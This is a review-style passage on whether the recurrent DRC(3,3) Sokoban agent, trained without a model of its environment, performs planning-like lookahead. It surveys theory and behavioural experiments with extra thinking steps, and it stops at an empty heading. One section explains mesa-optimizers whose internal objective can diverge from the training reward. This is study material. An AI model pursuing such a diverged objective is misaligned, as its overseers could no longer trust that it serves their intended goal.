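# Planning-like computation in model-free recurrent agents trained to generalize

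## Sokoban, model-free learning and the recurrent network

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Some neural networks trained this way come to behave as though they plan, although nobody gave them a model of their surroundings or a routine for searching through possible moves. The best-studied one plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed this network and reported in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that it solved 99% of levels it had not seen in training. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set when they first made it stand still for a few steps while its input image stayed the same.

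The gain from standing still is the stranger result, because a fixed set of reactions would not benefit from a pause. Some useful computation must still be under way when the network would normally make its first move. One possible explanation is that training uses hundreds of thousands of different levels, so memorized answers are of little use and training may favour networks that work out each level afresh. On this account, the pressure to generalize produces lookahead, meaning internal computation about future states or actions that affects the present choice. But Sokoban itself penalizes short-sighted moves, the network's architecture reflects the board's spatial layout, and the network gets several rounds of computation for every move. Any of these might be the explanation instead.

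### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and usually the reward. Model-based methods acquire such a model and then plan with it. Model-free methods work without one, estimating directly from experience which actions are good or how much reward lies ahead.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described MuZero, a clear example of a model-based agent, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One part of MuZero, the model, takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. Before each move, a tree search uses the model repeatedly, following some continuations further than others, and MuZero then picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it. In chess, Go and shogi, each search ran 800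 simulations. A model-free agent has no explicit model or search in its code, only weights that training has adjusted to increase reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether something equivalent has formed among those weights.

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) brought Sokoban into this debate in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using it to show what a learned model could add. They expected agents to benefit from simulating moves internally, much as human players have to think ahead. Their program generated a new level for each episode (of 40 million levels, fewer than 0.7% were repeats), which ruled out memorizing particular puzzles. Their standard model-free network solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion training steps.

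Guez and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, asked whether planning could arise without anyone building it in. They cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 work for the idea of spreading a planning computation over several time steps in a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Later studies had partly supported the idea, but they thought it still lacked a comprehensive demonstration.

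### The puzzle and its levels

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with a player, some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by stepping into it. If a wall or another box blocks the push, nothing moves. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target, and any box can go on any target.

The player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner is stuck there permanently because walls occupy the squares where the player would need to stand to push it out. A box against an unbroken wall can only move along that wall, so it cannot reach a target unless one lies along it. Other mistakes are harder to notice, such as pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target, which may block the only corridor to the remaining targets. The problem may not become apparent until thirty moves later.

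According to the web page *Pushing Blocks*, Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick showed in 1995 that Sokoban is NP-hard, and Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving one.

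That theorem concerns levels of unlimited size, but the levels in these experiments have an interior of 8×8 squares and four boxes. This allows at most about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player, which a conventional search program can handle. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) computed optimal solutions with the standard search algorithm A\*, which took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor. The network is interesting because it plays without such a program.

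The standard collection of levels is Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues released publicly (*boxoban levels*, 2018). An algorithm generated every level (procedural generation), and each has four boxes on a 10×10 grid, including the surrounding wall. The unfiltered grade has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium grade has 450,000 for training and 50,000 for validation, and the hard grade has 3,332 levels.

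Guez and colleagues graded levels as medium or hard according to whether their own networks could solve them. For the medium grade, they trained a small version of their network and wiped its memory after every move. It still solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this network had not solved after ten attempts. For the hard grade, they trained the larger network on a mix of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then kept the medium levels that it had not solved after ten attempts. A medium level is therefore roughly one that a network fails to solve if it keeps no memory of its computation from the previous move, which makes such levels useful for detecting planning spread over time. The grades track difficulty for this family of networks, and a person or a search program might rank the levels quite differently.

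An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and earns 10 for finishing the level. Each step also carries a small penalty, which Guez and colleagues report as 0.01 points and Taufeeque and colleagues as 0.1. The median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 moves, so a level of that length, worth 14 points before penalties, yields 13.7 points with the smaller penalty and 11 with the larger. This tenfold difference in penalty matters for any experiment in which the agent wastes moves. Episodes end after about 120 steps even if the level is unsolved.

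This reward scheme gives no signal when a push makes the level unsolvable. An agent that blocks a corridor while putting a box on a target still gets its point at once, and loses only the later points it can no longer earn.

### Inside DRC(3,3)

Guez and colleagues named their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs them N times for each move. Most later research concerns DRC(3,3).

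At each move, the network receives an image of the board. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the image is 10×10 pixels, with one coloured pixel per square. An encoder made of two convolutional layers turns the image into 32 grids of numbers, called channels. A convolutional layer computes the new numbers for each square from a small window of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The channels keep the layout of the level, so the numbers at row 4, column 7 correspond to the square in that position.

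The encoded picture then enters three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit that stores numbers in a cell state and controls them with gates, which are multipliers it recomputes at each step. To update the cell state, the unit multiplies the old state by a "forget" gate and adds a new candidate multiplied by an "input" gate. An "output" gate then scales what the unit passes on. A ConvLSTM works the same way, but its cell state has the shape of the board and it uses convolutions over 3×3 windows. Each layer receives the encoded picture, the current output of the layer below, and its own previous output. The bottom layer receives the top layer's previous output in place of input from a layer below.

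One pass through the three layers is a tick, and DRC(3,3) makes three ticks per move. The layers have different weights from one another, but every tick uses the same ones. Three layers times three ticks gives nine layers of sequential computation behind each action, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, point out. In symbols:

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

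Here $s_{t-1}$ is the memory of all three layers after the previous move, $i_t$ is the encoded picture at the current move, $f$ is one tick, and $s_t$ is the resulting memory. The innermost $f$ runs first.

If the picture stays the same for another step, the network applies $f$ three more times to its latest memory, with the same weights and the same input. Researchers call this a thinking step when the agent's chosen action is not carried out. Five thinking steps therefore add fifteen applications of $f$. Waiting should help if each application improves the network's answer a little, but should do nothing if the answer settles within the first three.

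With 3×3 windows, a number can influence only adjacent squares within one layer, so the effect of a distant wall takes many layers to arrive. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut they call pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, passes these values through a linear map, and copies the result to every square as an additional input at the next tick. The numbers at one square can then depend on, for example, whether some target is still empty, though the summary does not give that target's position. Another input marks the edge of the board, because a convolution treats all squares alike and would otherwise have little information about where the board ends.

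After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's output into a list and feeds it to a fully connected layer of 256 units. From this layer it computes a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value, which is a single number that estimates the reward still to come.

Taufeeque and colleagues count 1,285,125 parameters in their DRC(3,3), while the original paper reported about 2 million for the same design. After corresponding with the original team, they concluded that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layer, which has 3,200 inputs for each of its 256 units and therefore more than 819,000 weights. That leaves fewer than half a million for all computation on the grid, including the recurrent computation.

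### How reward shapes the weights

The training method is actor-critic: the policy output is the actor and the value output is the critic. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate and changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate of it, $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and $\nabla$ denotes the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. An action that led to more than the critic estimated becomes more likely, and one that led to less becomes rarer. The critic meanwhile learns to estimate better. The return is a discounted sum, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, so the 10 points for finishing a 30-move level count for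 only about 4 at the start. Both groups used an algorithm called IMPALA, which gathers play from a couple of hundred copies of the game at once and corrects for the fact that some of it comes from slightly outdated weights.

Nothing in this training procedure rewards the network for predicting the next board. The critic is trained to predict reward, but not the future positions of boxes. If the network still learns to represent the square a box will occupy twenty moves later, it is probably because doing so helped it choose actions or estimate their value.

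### What counts as planning

Many definitions of planning require an agent to deliberate with a model, considering possible future situations and choosing a sequence of actions accordingly. These definitions rule out a network with no explicit model, whatever experiments show. Guez and colleagues objected by imagining a deep network trained on examples until it imitates such a planner almost perfectly, and asking whether a definition of planning should exclude it.

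They preferred to judge planning by behaviour. They proposed that a planner should generalize with relative ease, because it can work out an answer on the spot, whereas a simple function will struggle to predict accurately for every position in a vast space. A planner should also learn from relatively little data, on the intuition that learning the rules of chess takes fewer examples than learning the value of every position. Finally, it should play better with more time to think.

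Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, thought that this only partly answered the question, since complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. A heuristic here is a rule that maps features of the current situation to an action without working out consequences. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. It doesn't need an explicit world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. These conditions concern the network's internal computation, so testing them means reading and editing its activations. Evaluation is probably the hardest to establish, because a route stored in the activations is good evidence that the network has formed a plan but doesn't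 show whether the network evaluated that route before the agent took it.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, which is a very weak notion because anything that keeps acting has one. Their more substantive condition concerns how the network represents the plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's current internal state, $s_k$ a hypothetical later state of the game, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes there. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, can predict the later actions from the current internal state, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ with sufficient accuracy, and if editing $z_t$ changes those actions in the way $m$ predicts. Search is more demanding, since the network must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate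 their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value.

A system could pass the behavioural test without doing any search. For example, a network could solve loop-free mazes by applying one rule to every square on every tick: an open square closes if it has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the exit. Dead ends would fill in from their tips until only the route from start to exit was open, and the agent would walk along it. This network would handle mazes it had never met. A modest number of examples might be enough to train it, because it would have only one local rule to learn. Extra time would also help, because a long dead end takes many ticks to fill and an agent that sets off early may wander into one.

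A network that found routes by closing off dead ends would represent its plan causally, because an observer could read the route from the open squares before the agent moved, and could divert the agent by closing some squares and reopening others. But the network would never generate two routes, compare them and choose the better one. Whether it would evaluate plans in the sense of Bush and colleagues is debatable. Closing off a dead end resembles judging the routes that lead there, but the network never follows a route to see where it goes. A Sokoban network might work in a similar way, and we couldn't tell from its success rate or from how much it gains by waiting.

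## Theoretical reasons why varied environments might select for lookahead

The main argument that varied training selects for lookahead is that routes memorized for the training mazes don't help in a new maze, whereas a short rule such as closing off dead ends works in any maze without loops. This argument is weaker than it first seems, mostly because heuristics are also short and reusable.

### Learned optimization

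Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the argument in general form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that earn more reward. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective directly, so a Sokoban network might, for example, score its plans by how many boxes end up on targets, and do well in training without representing the discounted reward.

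Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, whatever its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A network that solves Sokoban levels could be a mesa-optimizer or a collection of well-tuned rules, and the claim that DRC(3,3) is a mesa-optimizer rests on studies of its weights. A network that only closed off dead ends wouldn't qualify, because it would never compare the scores of different routes.

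Hubinger and colleagues treat optimization as a quantity of work, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Reaching a given standard of play takes some minimum number of halvings. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it on the spot once it sees the level. Work done in advance has to be shared among all the levels, while work done on the spot goes entirely into the current one. Their toy model says that training will settle on

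$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

where $P$ is the number of bits that training can supply, $N$ is the number of different levels, $x$ is the number of bits the network contributes by itself on each level, and $f(x)$ is what training must spend to build a network capable of that.

Suppose, hypothetically, that training can supply 10,000 bits in total, and that building a procedure that contributes 10 bits on every level uses 2,000 of them. With one level, tuning alone supplies 10,000 bits, while building the procedure reduces the total to 8,010. With 1,000 levels, tuning alone supplies 10 bits per level, while building the procedure raises this to 8 + 10 = 18. The two approaches are equal at 200 levels.

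The argument depends mostly on the division by $N$, which is only right if every level needs a completely distinct policy. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption openly and call some of their simplifications questionable. Sokoban violates the assumption because a box in a corner is stuck in every level, so teaching the network to avoid corners helps in all 900,000 training levels. They also concede that $N$ is vague, because an environment can vary endlessly in its details but stay much the same at a coarser scale. The effective $N$ for Sokoban lies somewhere between 1 and 900,000, and the formula provides no way to work out which side of the break-even point it falls on.

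A second argument in their paper doesn't depend on varied environments. Training tends to favour simple policies, and for a long enough maze, a general method for finding a path is simpler than a list of every turn. If the preference for simplicity is strong, training on a single maze could therefore produce a general maze-solver. If this happens in Sokoban, the number of parameters may matter more than the number of levels.

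Limits on computation time work against lookahead. When a network has little time to act, working out useful rules during training is more effective than leaving that work to the network at run time. Limits on size have mixed effects, since a small network is under more pressure to compress but can represent fewer algorithms. DRC(3,3) has shared weights, which force it to be compact. Its nine layers of computation per move are too few for a long search, but its memory lets it carry unfinished work into the next move. Hubinger and colleagues single out recurrent networks for this reason. The architecture therefore favours compact, repeated procedures whatever levels it is trained on.

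Even if lookahead would earn more reward, training may not be able to find it. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so a procedure can develop only if its unfinished versions already earn more reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A partly developed tree search may earn no extra reward, but a procedure that learns to trace a route one square further at a time could be useful at every stage of its development. Training might therefore find the route-tracing procedure even if a tree search would play better.

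### Counting positions

Take one layout with 30 open squares. Four interchangeable boxes can occupy those squares in 27,405 ways, and the agent can stand on any of the remaining 26, which makes

$$\binom{30}{4} \times 26 = 27{,}405 \times 26 = 712{,}530$$

positions. Recording one of four moves takes two bits, so a full table for this layout needs about 1.4 million bits. If each of DRC(3,3)'s roughly 1.3 million parameters were 32 bits of pure storage, the whole network could hold about 29 such tables. Moving the targets changes the right answers too, and the same squares allow 27,405 choices of target, or about 19.5 billion combinations of position and targets for one arrangement of walls.

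A network could use less memory by storing one solution per level and ignoring all other positions. At roughly 30 moves each, solutions to 900,000 levels would still take about 54 million bits, more than the 41 million that the parameters would hold. Neither kind of table has an entry for a level with different walls.

A breadth-first search needs no stored entries. It lists every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on, skipping those it has already seen, until it finds one with all the boxes on targets. A programmer can write this in a few dozen lines, and it works on every layout. But it is slow, because it may visit hundreds of thousands of positions before making its first move. DRC(3,3) has far less computation available, so any search it performs must be far more selective.

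The number of layouts makes it implausible that the agent memorizes a solution to each one. The agent could still rely on heuristics instead of lookahead, because a rule like "never push a box into an empty corner" is also short and applies to every layout.

### What extra computation can buy

Some positions may need more computation than a network can do before it moves, however well training sets its weights. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They model a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealization of a computer program, which reads a binary description of the state and outputs one of two actions. A policy has time budget $g$ if it always outputs an action within $g(n)$ steps when the description is $n$ bits long. They also cap the program's length, but the cap can be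 arbitrarily large.

The policy hierarchy theorem applies to any time budget $t$ and smaller budget $g$ that grows more slowly than $t/\log t$, such as $n^3$ and $n^2$. For any such pair, there is a reinforcement learning task whose optimal policy runs in time proportional to $t$, while every policy limited to $g$ does arbitrarily worse.

The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, the classical result that computers can solve strictly more problems with more time. It constructs a task in which each state contains the text of a program followed by padding. A machine called $D$ runs that program on the state and outputs the opposite answer, which is defined as the correct action. A fast policy therefore gives the wrong answer on any state that contains its own text. $D$ needs the larger budget because it has to finish simulating the program before it can output the opposite answer. Simulation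 has an overhead that depends on the program's length, and the padding makes the state long enough for the larger budget to cover this overhead. Because program length has a cap, one minimum amount of padding works for every program.

"Arbitrarily worse" has a narrow meaning here. A right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs $R$. The task picks a program at random from all binary strings of up to $K$ symbols, so a fast policy meets its own text with probability $1/(2^{K+1}-2)$, and its expected return is at most

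$$-\frac{R}{2^{K+1}-2}$$

Raising $R$ makes the guaranteed loss arbitrarily large, but with $R$ fixed at 1 and $K$ at only 100, it is about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. The theorem guarantees that a fast policy makes some mistake, which the task can penalize by any amount, but not that it makes mistakes often.

The theorem on long-horizon generalization bears more directly on training. Each correct action in this task removes one symbol of padding, so more padding means a longer task. The policy earns $R$ when the padding is gone, and a wrong action ends the episode with no reward. Training uses only strings below a certain length. Because there are finitely many of these, a policy can match the optimum on all of them by looking up answers in a table in constant time, as long as the table fits under the cap. But on infinitely many longer tasks, which contain the policy's own program, its first action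 is wrong and it earns nothing. The optimal policy completes all of these tasks.

A policy can therefore get a perfect training score without having a general method. More time doesn't guarantee one either, because a policy with the larger budget can use the same lookup table, and the training reward wouldn't penalize it for doing so. The theorem shows that a better policy exists within the larger budget, but not that gradient descent would find it. Still, recurrent networks that ran more steps usually did better in the experiments that Ghugare and colleagues report.

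These results are also hard to apply to Sokoban, whose levels don't contain the text of the program playing them. All Boxoban levels are the same size, so there are finitely many, and in principle a large enough table could give the solution to each in constant time. Sokoban's PSPACE-completeness is a better reason to think that large boards need a lot of computation, but it concerns the worst cases, which a level generator may rarely produce. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that Boolean circuits would resemble neural networks more closely than their Turing machines do.

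One of their remarks does fit DRC(3,3) well. They suggest that a shortage of computation can act like missing information, so that memory helps an agent even when it sees the whole state. The Sokoban image shows the whole state, so if the network benefits from memory, it is probably because it keeps the results of earlier computation.

### Whether competent agents must contain a world model

To look ahead, an agent needs some knowledge of what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have such knowledge, in the sense that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices. Their agent receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent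 counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the probability $p$ that any given action in any given state leads to a particular next state, with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the estimate inferred from the agent is off by at most 0.1 for $n = 51$ and 0.01 for $n = 5{,}001$. If the agent has only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error at $n = 51$ is about 0.14.

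The extraction method in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a crate on an icy floor moves on 70% of pushes. The agent must make 100 pushes, and its first action commits it to ending with either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. A competent agent bets on more than 50 when $r = 50$ and on at most 90 when $r = 90$. By raising $r$ one step at a time, the observer finds that the agent switches sides at around 70 and can conclude, without seeing any pushes, that a push works about 70% of the time.

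This result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which is optimal only at reaching goals in the very next state need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. In practice, the method may not need fully competent agents. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, it recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

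The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, fully visible and unchanging, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates the last condition because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so the agent can't repeat that push 100 times to count how often it has a given outcome. DRC(3,3) also doesn't take goals as input, and its goal is always to get the boxes onto the targets.

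Even if we could get around both problems, the extracted model would consist of one-step rules, such as that stepping into a box moves it one square unless something is in the way. A network might encode these rules and still choose its moves by heuristics. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, since the observer could run the same bets against its entries, but it would contain no lookahead. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt leaves open whether, and how, the agent represents the model internally.

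Later papers have loosened the assumptions without closing this gap. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. In the proof for hidden states, the best policy chooses once between the two bets and then moves at random until the trials are complete. Making that choice requires the transition probability, but not a plan for what comes after. Moving at random is optimal only because extra steps aren't penalized. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false with a time penalty, which Sokoban agents receive on every step.

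Uniform competence is an unrealistic assumption as well. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect deterministic policy that responds only to the current state can't keep its failure rate within any fixed bound below 1 as goals get deeper, and that there will always be some goal it fails. They instead offer guarantees for single transitions, which hold where the agent does well on goals that test that transition. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) likewise derive only partial world models, for agents that carry out intentions expressed in language.

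*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, and it distinguishes the claim that an agent can act well by using a predictive model from the claim that it must use one. In its results, what an agent must represent depends on what its tasks test, so an agent may lack distinctions that no task tests. This seems the most useful of the extensions for Sokoban because it shifts attention from the number of levels to their content. If good heuristics can solve a million training levels, training on those levels may select only for good heuristics.

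### The case for heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues expected heuristics to be the usual outcome at the time. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it is generally more efficient to do the optimization during training and produce finely tuned rules. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example.

The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* summarizes a related argument by a writer called beren. Model-free training does the computation in advance, by learning a function that maps a situation directly to an action or a value. This is called amortized computation, and it takes little compute each time the agent acts. But a policy learned for one reward may do badly under another, whereas an agent with a model and a planner could plan again. In Sokoban the layout changes but the reward doesn't, so training doesn't require the flexibility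 that an amortized policy lacks.

Heuristics could account for much of good play in Sokoban. A good player keeps boxes out of corners and off walls that have no target, fills the far end of a dead-end corridor first and leaves doorways clear. A convolutional network has to learn each local rule only once to apply it anywhere on the board. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish more than a billion situations, so a policy made of rules can respond sensibly to a level it has never seen. A value estimate learned from millions of games can indicate how promising a position is without simulating future moves. The memory-wiped network that Guez and colleagues used for grading could solve most unfiltered levels, so those levels evidently don't require computation that builds up over many moves, though the network may have looked ahead a little within each move.

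Heuristics should work poorly when they conflict. For example, filling the far target first may require temporarily blocking the doorway, which another heuristic might rule out, and the right order can depend on a sequence of pushes specific to that level. Training could add a rule for each kind of conflict, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly while the number of parameters stays fixed. Only experiments can show whether Boxoban levels are hard enough for this limit to matter.

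Heuristics and lookahead can also overlap. A simple rule applied repeatedly can carry information across the board. If that information concerns squares the agent will visit later and affects its next move, the network is looking ahead, even if it never compares two plans. Chess programs combine the two differently, using learned heuristics to guide an explicit search.

### Predictions for the experiments

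If variety produces lookahead, a network trained on a few levels should develop less of it than an identical network trained for the same time on many. The difference should appear in the activations as well as in scores on new levels, because better heuristics alone could raise the scores. If pressure to compress is responsible, shrinking the network should increase lookahead more than adding levels does. If Nayebi's results apply here, a smaller set of levels that simple rules can't solve should produce more lookahead than a huge set of easy ones.

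Researchers need to test the architecture separately, by keeping the training levels the same and removing ticks, layers or memory. If available computation is the main explanation, lookahead should then weaken.

Extra thinking time should help most on levels with long chains of dependent pushes, although such a gain wouldn't be enough to establish that the network searches. If the network forms plans, probes should be able to decode its future moves from its activations, and editing those activations should change the moves. Evidence of search would have to show that the network represented and evaluated alternatives that it then dropped.

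Finally, a general procedure should work on boards larger than any in training if the network gets more ticks to run it. Rules tuned to 10×10 boards should start to fail on larger boards, no matter how many ticks the network gets.

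## Behaviour on new puzzles and with extra thinking time

If DRC(3,3) works out each level afresh, it should do well on levels it has never seen. Guez and colleagues trained it for a billion steps on the 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested it on other levels from the same generator. It solved 80% of the test levels after 20 million steps and 99% by the end of training. Episodes last about 30 to 120 steps, so the network would have played each training level between 9 and 37 times, but anything it memorized wouldn't help on the test levels.

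Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy for two billion steps, also on unfiltered levels only. (The same group later extended this first version as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.) Their network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of the 50,000 medium validation levels and 42.8% of the hard levels. The drop is partly due to how the levels were graded, since the medium and hard sets consist of levels that related networks had failed.

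Guez and colleagues also added boxes without enlarging the board. With seven boxes instead of the four used in training, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5% but stayed above 90%, while the smaller DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5%. In the same setup, the success rate of Weber and colleagues' imagination-augmented agent, which has an explicit learned model, had fallen by 34%.

On a layout with 30 open squares, going from four boxes to seven raises the number of positions from about 0.7 million to 47 million, so the network can't be relying on having seen positions like these before. But it could still be using good heuristics, which should also work with seven boxes, at least until the boxes start to get in each other's way. For example, a rule such as "keep boxes out of corners" applies to a fifth box as well as to the first four.

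### Forced pauses

To test whether the network could use more time, Guez and colleagues replaced the agent's first actions with up to ten that had no effect, so that it kept computing on an unchanged picture. Across five trained networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, success rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, which flattens the board into a list of numbers and loses its layout, gained nothing, so recurrence alone is evidently not enough. However, the plain LSTM also played much worse (a larger version solved only 74% of unfiltered levels), and a network without a sound method has little to gain from extra time.

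Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test on all 50,000 medium validation levels. Success rose from 76.6% without a pause to 81.3% with six thinking steps, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, or about 6% more levels solved. Six was the best of the lengths they tried. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that success stays flat or declines slightly after that, and the revised version of the paper reports a small drop beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues) gives the same 4.7% for ten repetitions of the first picture, but the difference between six and ten matters little if the curve is that flat. The network seems to get most of the available benefit from about 18 extra ticks, whereas an exhaustive search would keep solving more levels the longer it ran.

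Although thinking time helps on average, it hurts performance on some levels. Six thinking steps turned 6.87% of all levels from failures into successes and 2.23% from successes into failures. The agent originally failed 23.4% of levels, so after the pause it solved about three in ten of the levels it had failed. On another 19% of levels, it succeeded either way but earned a higher return after the pause, mostly through shorter solutions, and on 5% it succeeded either way but earned a lower return. In one of the slower cases, the agent started with a different box after thinking and wasted moves walking back for the one it had passed over. So with more computation, the agent sometimes replaces a workable plan with a worse one.

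### Which levels need the time

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the medium levels by how many thinking steps the network needed to solve them, and used A\* to find optimal solutions. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This suggests that the network doesn't just need a few steps to fill its memory, which holds nothing about a level at the start, because that delay should be roughly the same for every level. DRC(1,1) also solves more levels after a pause, but the ones it solves only after a long pause don't have longer optimal solutions than the rest.

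A second measure of difficulty is the number of positions A\* has to expand (work out the possible next moves from) before it finds a solution. This number was only weakly related to the thinking time the network needed, and the results for short pauses were noisy. The relationship is probably weak because the number depends on the heuristic A\* uses to choose which position to expand next. The heuristic here was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, counted in squares as though there were no walls. Where walls force long detours, this estimate is misleading, and A\* expands positions unnecessarily. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network has different heuristics.

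The comparison is therefore evidence that the network doesn't run something close to this particular search, but it is little evidence about search in general. We would also expect this result from a procedure that never compares alternatives and only extends a route by a square or two at a time, because it would take longer on long solutions, however many wrong turns the level contained.

A different kind of network shows a similar dependence on length without any forced pause. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Boxoban that carries no memory from one move to the next. For each move, it applies one block of layers repeatedly until its action probabilities stop changing. In solved episodes, the average number of loops rose almost steadily from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. In failed episodes, the number of loops had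 no meaningful relation to the pushes remaining. The reward doesn't depend on the number of loops, so this pattern probably reflects how long the computation takes to settle rather than a learned tendency to loop more on hard positions.

### Pushing the first box too early

Without a pause, the agent seems to fail some levels because it places its early boxes too quickly. On levels that it solves with six thinking steps but not with none, it gets its first box onto a target about four steps earlier when it doesn't pause, and the second and third boxes also arrive earlier. Across all levels, however, a pause makes every box arrive sooner, so thinking doesn't slow the agent in general.

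Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also report that on the rescued levels the fourth box reaches a target sooner after thinking, but this result is harder to interpret. Without a pause the agent failed these levels, so it never had all four boxes on targets at once. A fourth box could therefore reach a target only if another had already come off one, and the time reported for runs without a pause must come from these rather unusual episodes.

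In one level that the agent fails without a pause, it first pushes a box, C, one square to the right. It then goes back for another box, A, but by then a third box, B, can no longer reach its target. The agent puts C and a fourth box, D, on their targets and then mostly stands still. After six thinking steps, it pushes A first and solves the level. The push on C was harmful only because of its later effect on another box, which an agent should be able to foresee by planning but not by following a short-sighted rule.

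Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training may leave this mistake in place because acting without waiting usually earns more reward. Their trained network fails only 0.7% of unfiltered levels, the difficulty it trained on. After discounting, finishing a 30-move level is worth only about 4 points at the start. Routinely waiting six steps could therefore earn at most 0.03 extra points per level from finishing more levels, while the penalties for those steps would total about 0.56. But on a level the agent would otherwise fail, waiting loses almost nothing because the agent would receive the step penalties until the time limit anyway, so the best policy would be to wait only on the levels that need it.

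Some mistakes seem to reflect a limit of the agent's method more than a lack of thinking time. In one medium training level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, endlessly replacing one with the other. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a 1973 problem that planners can't solve if they work on one subgoal at a time and can't interleave the steps. They say such cases are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes.

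### Pacing

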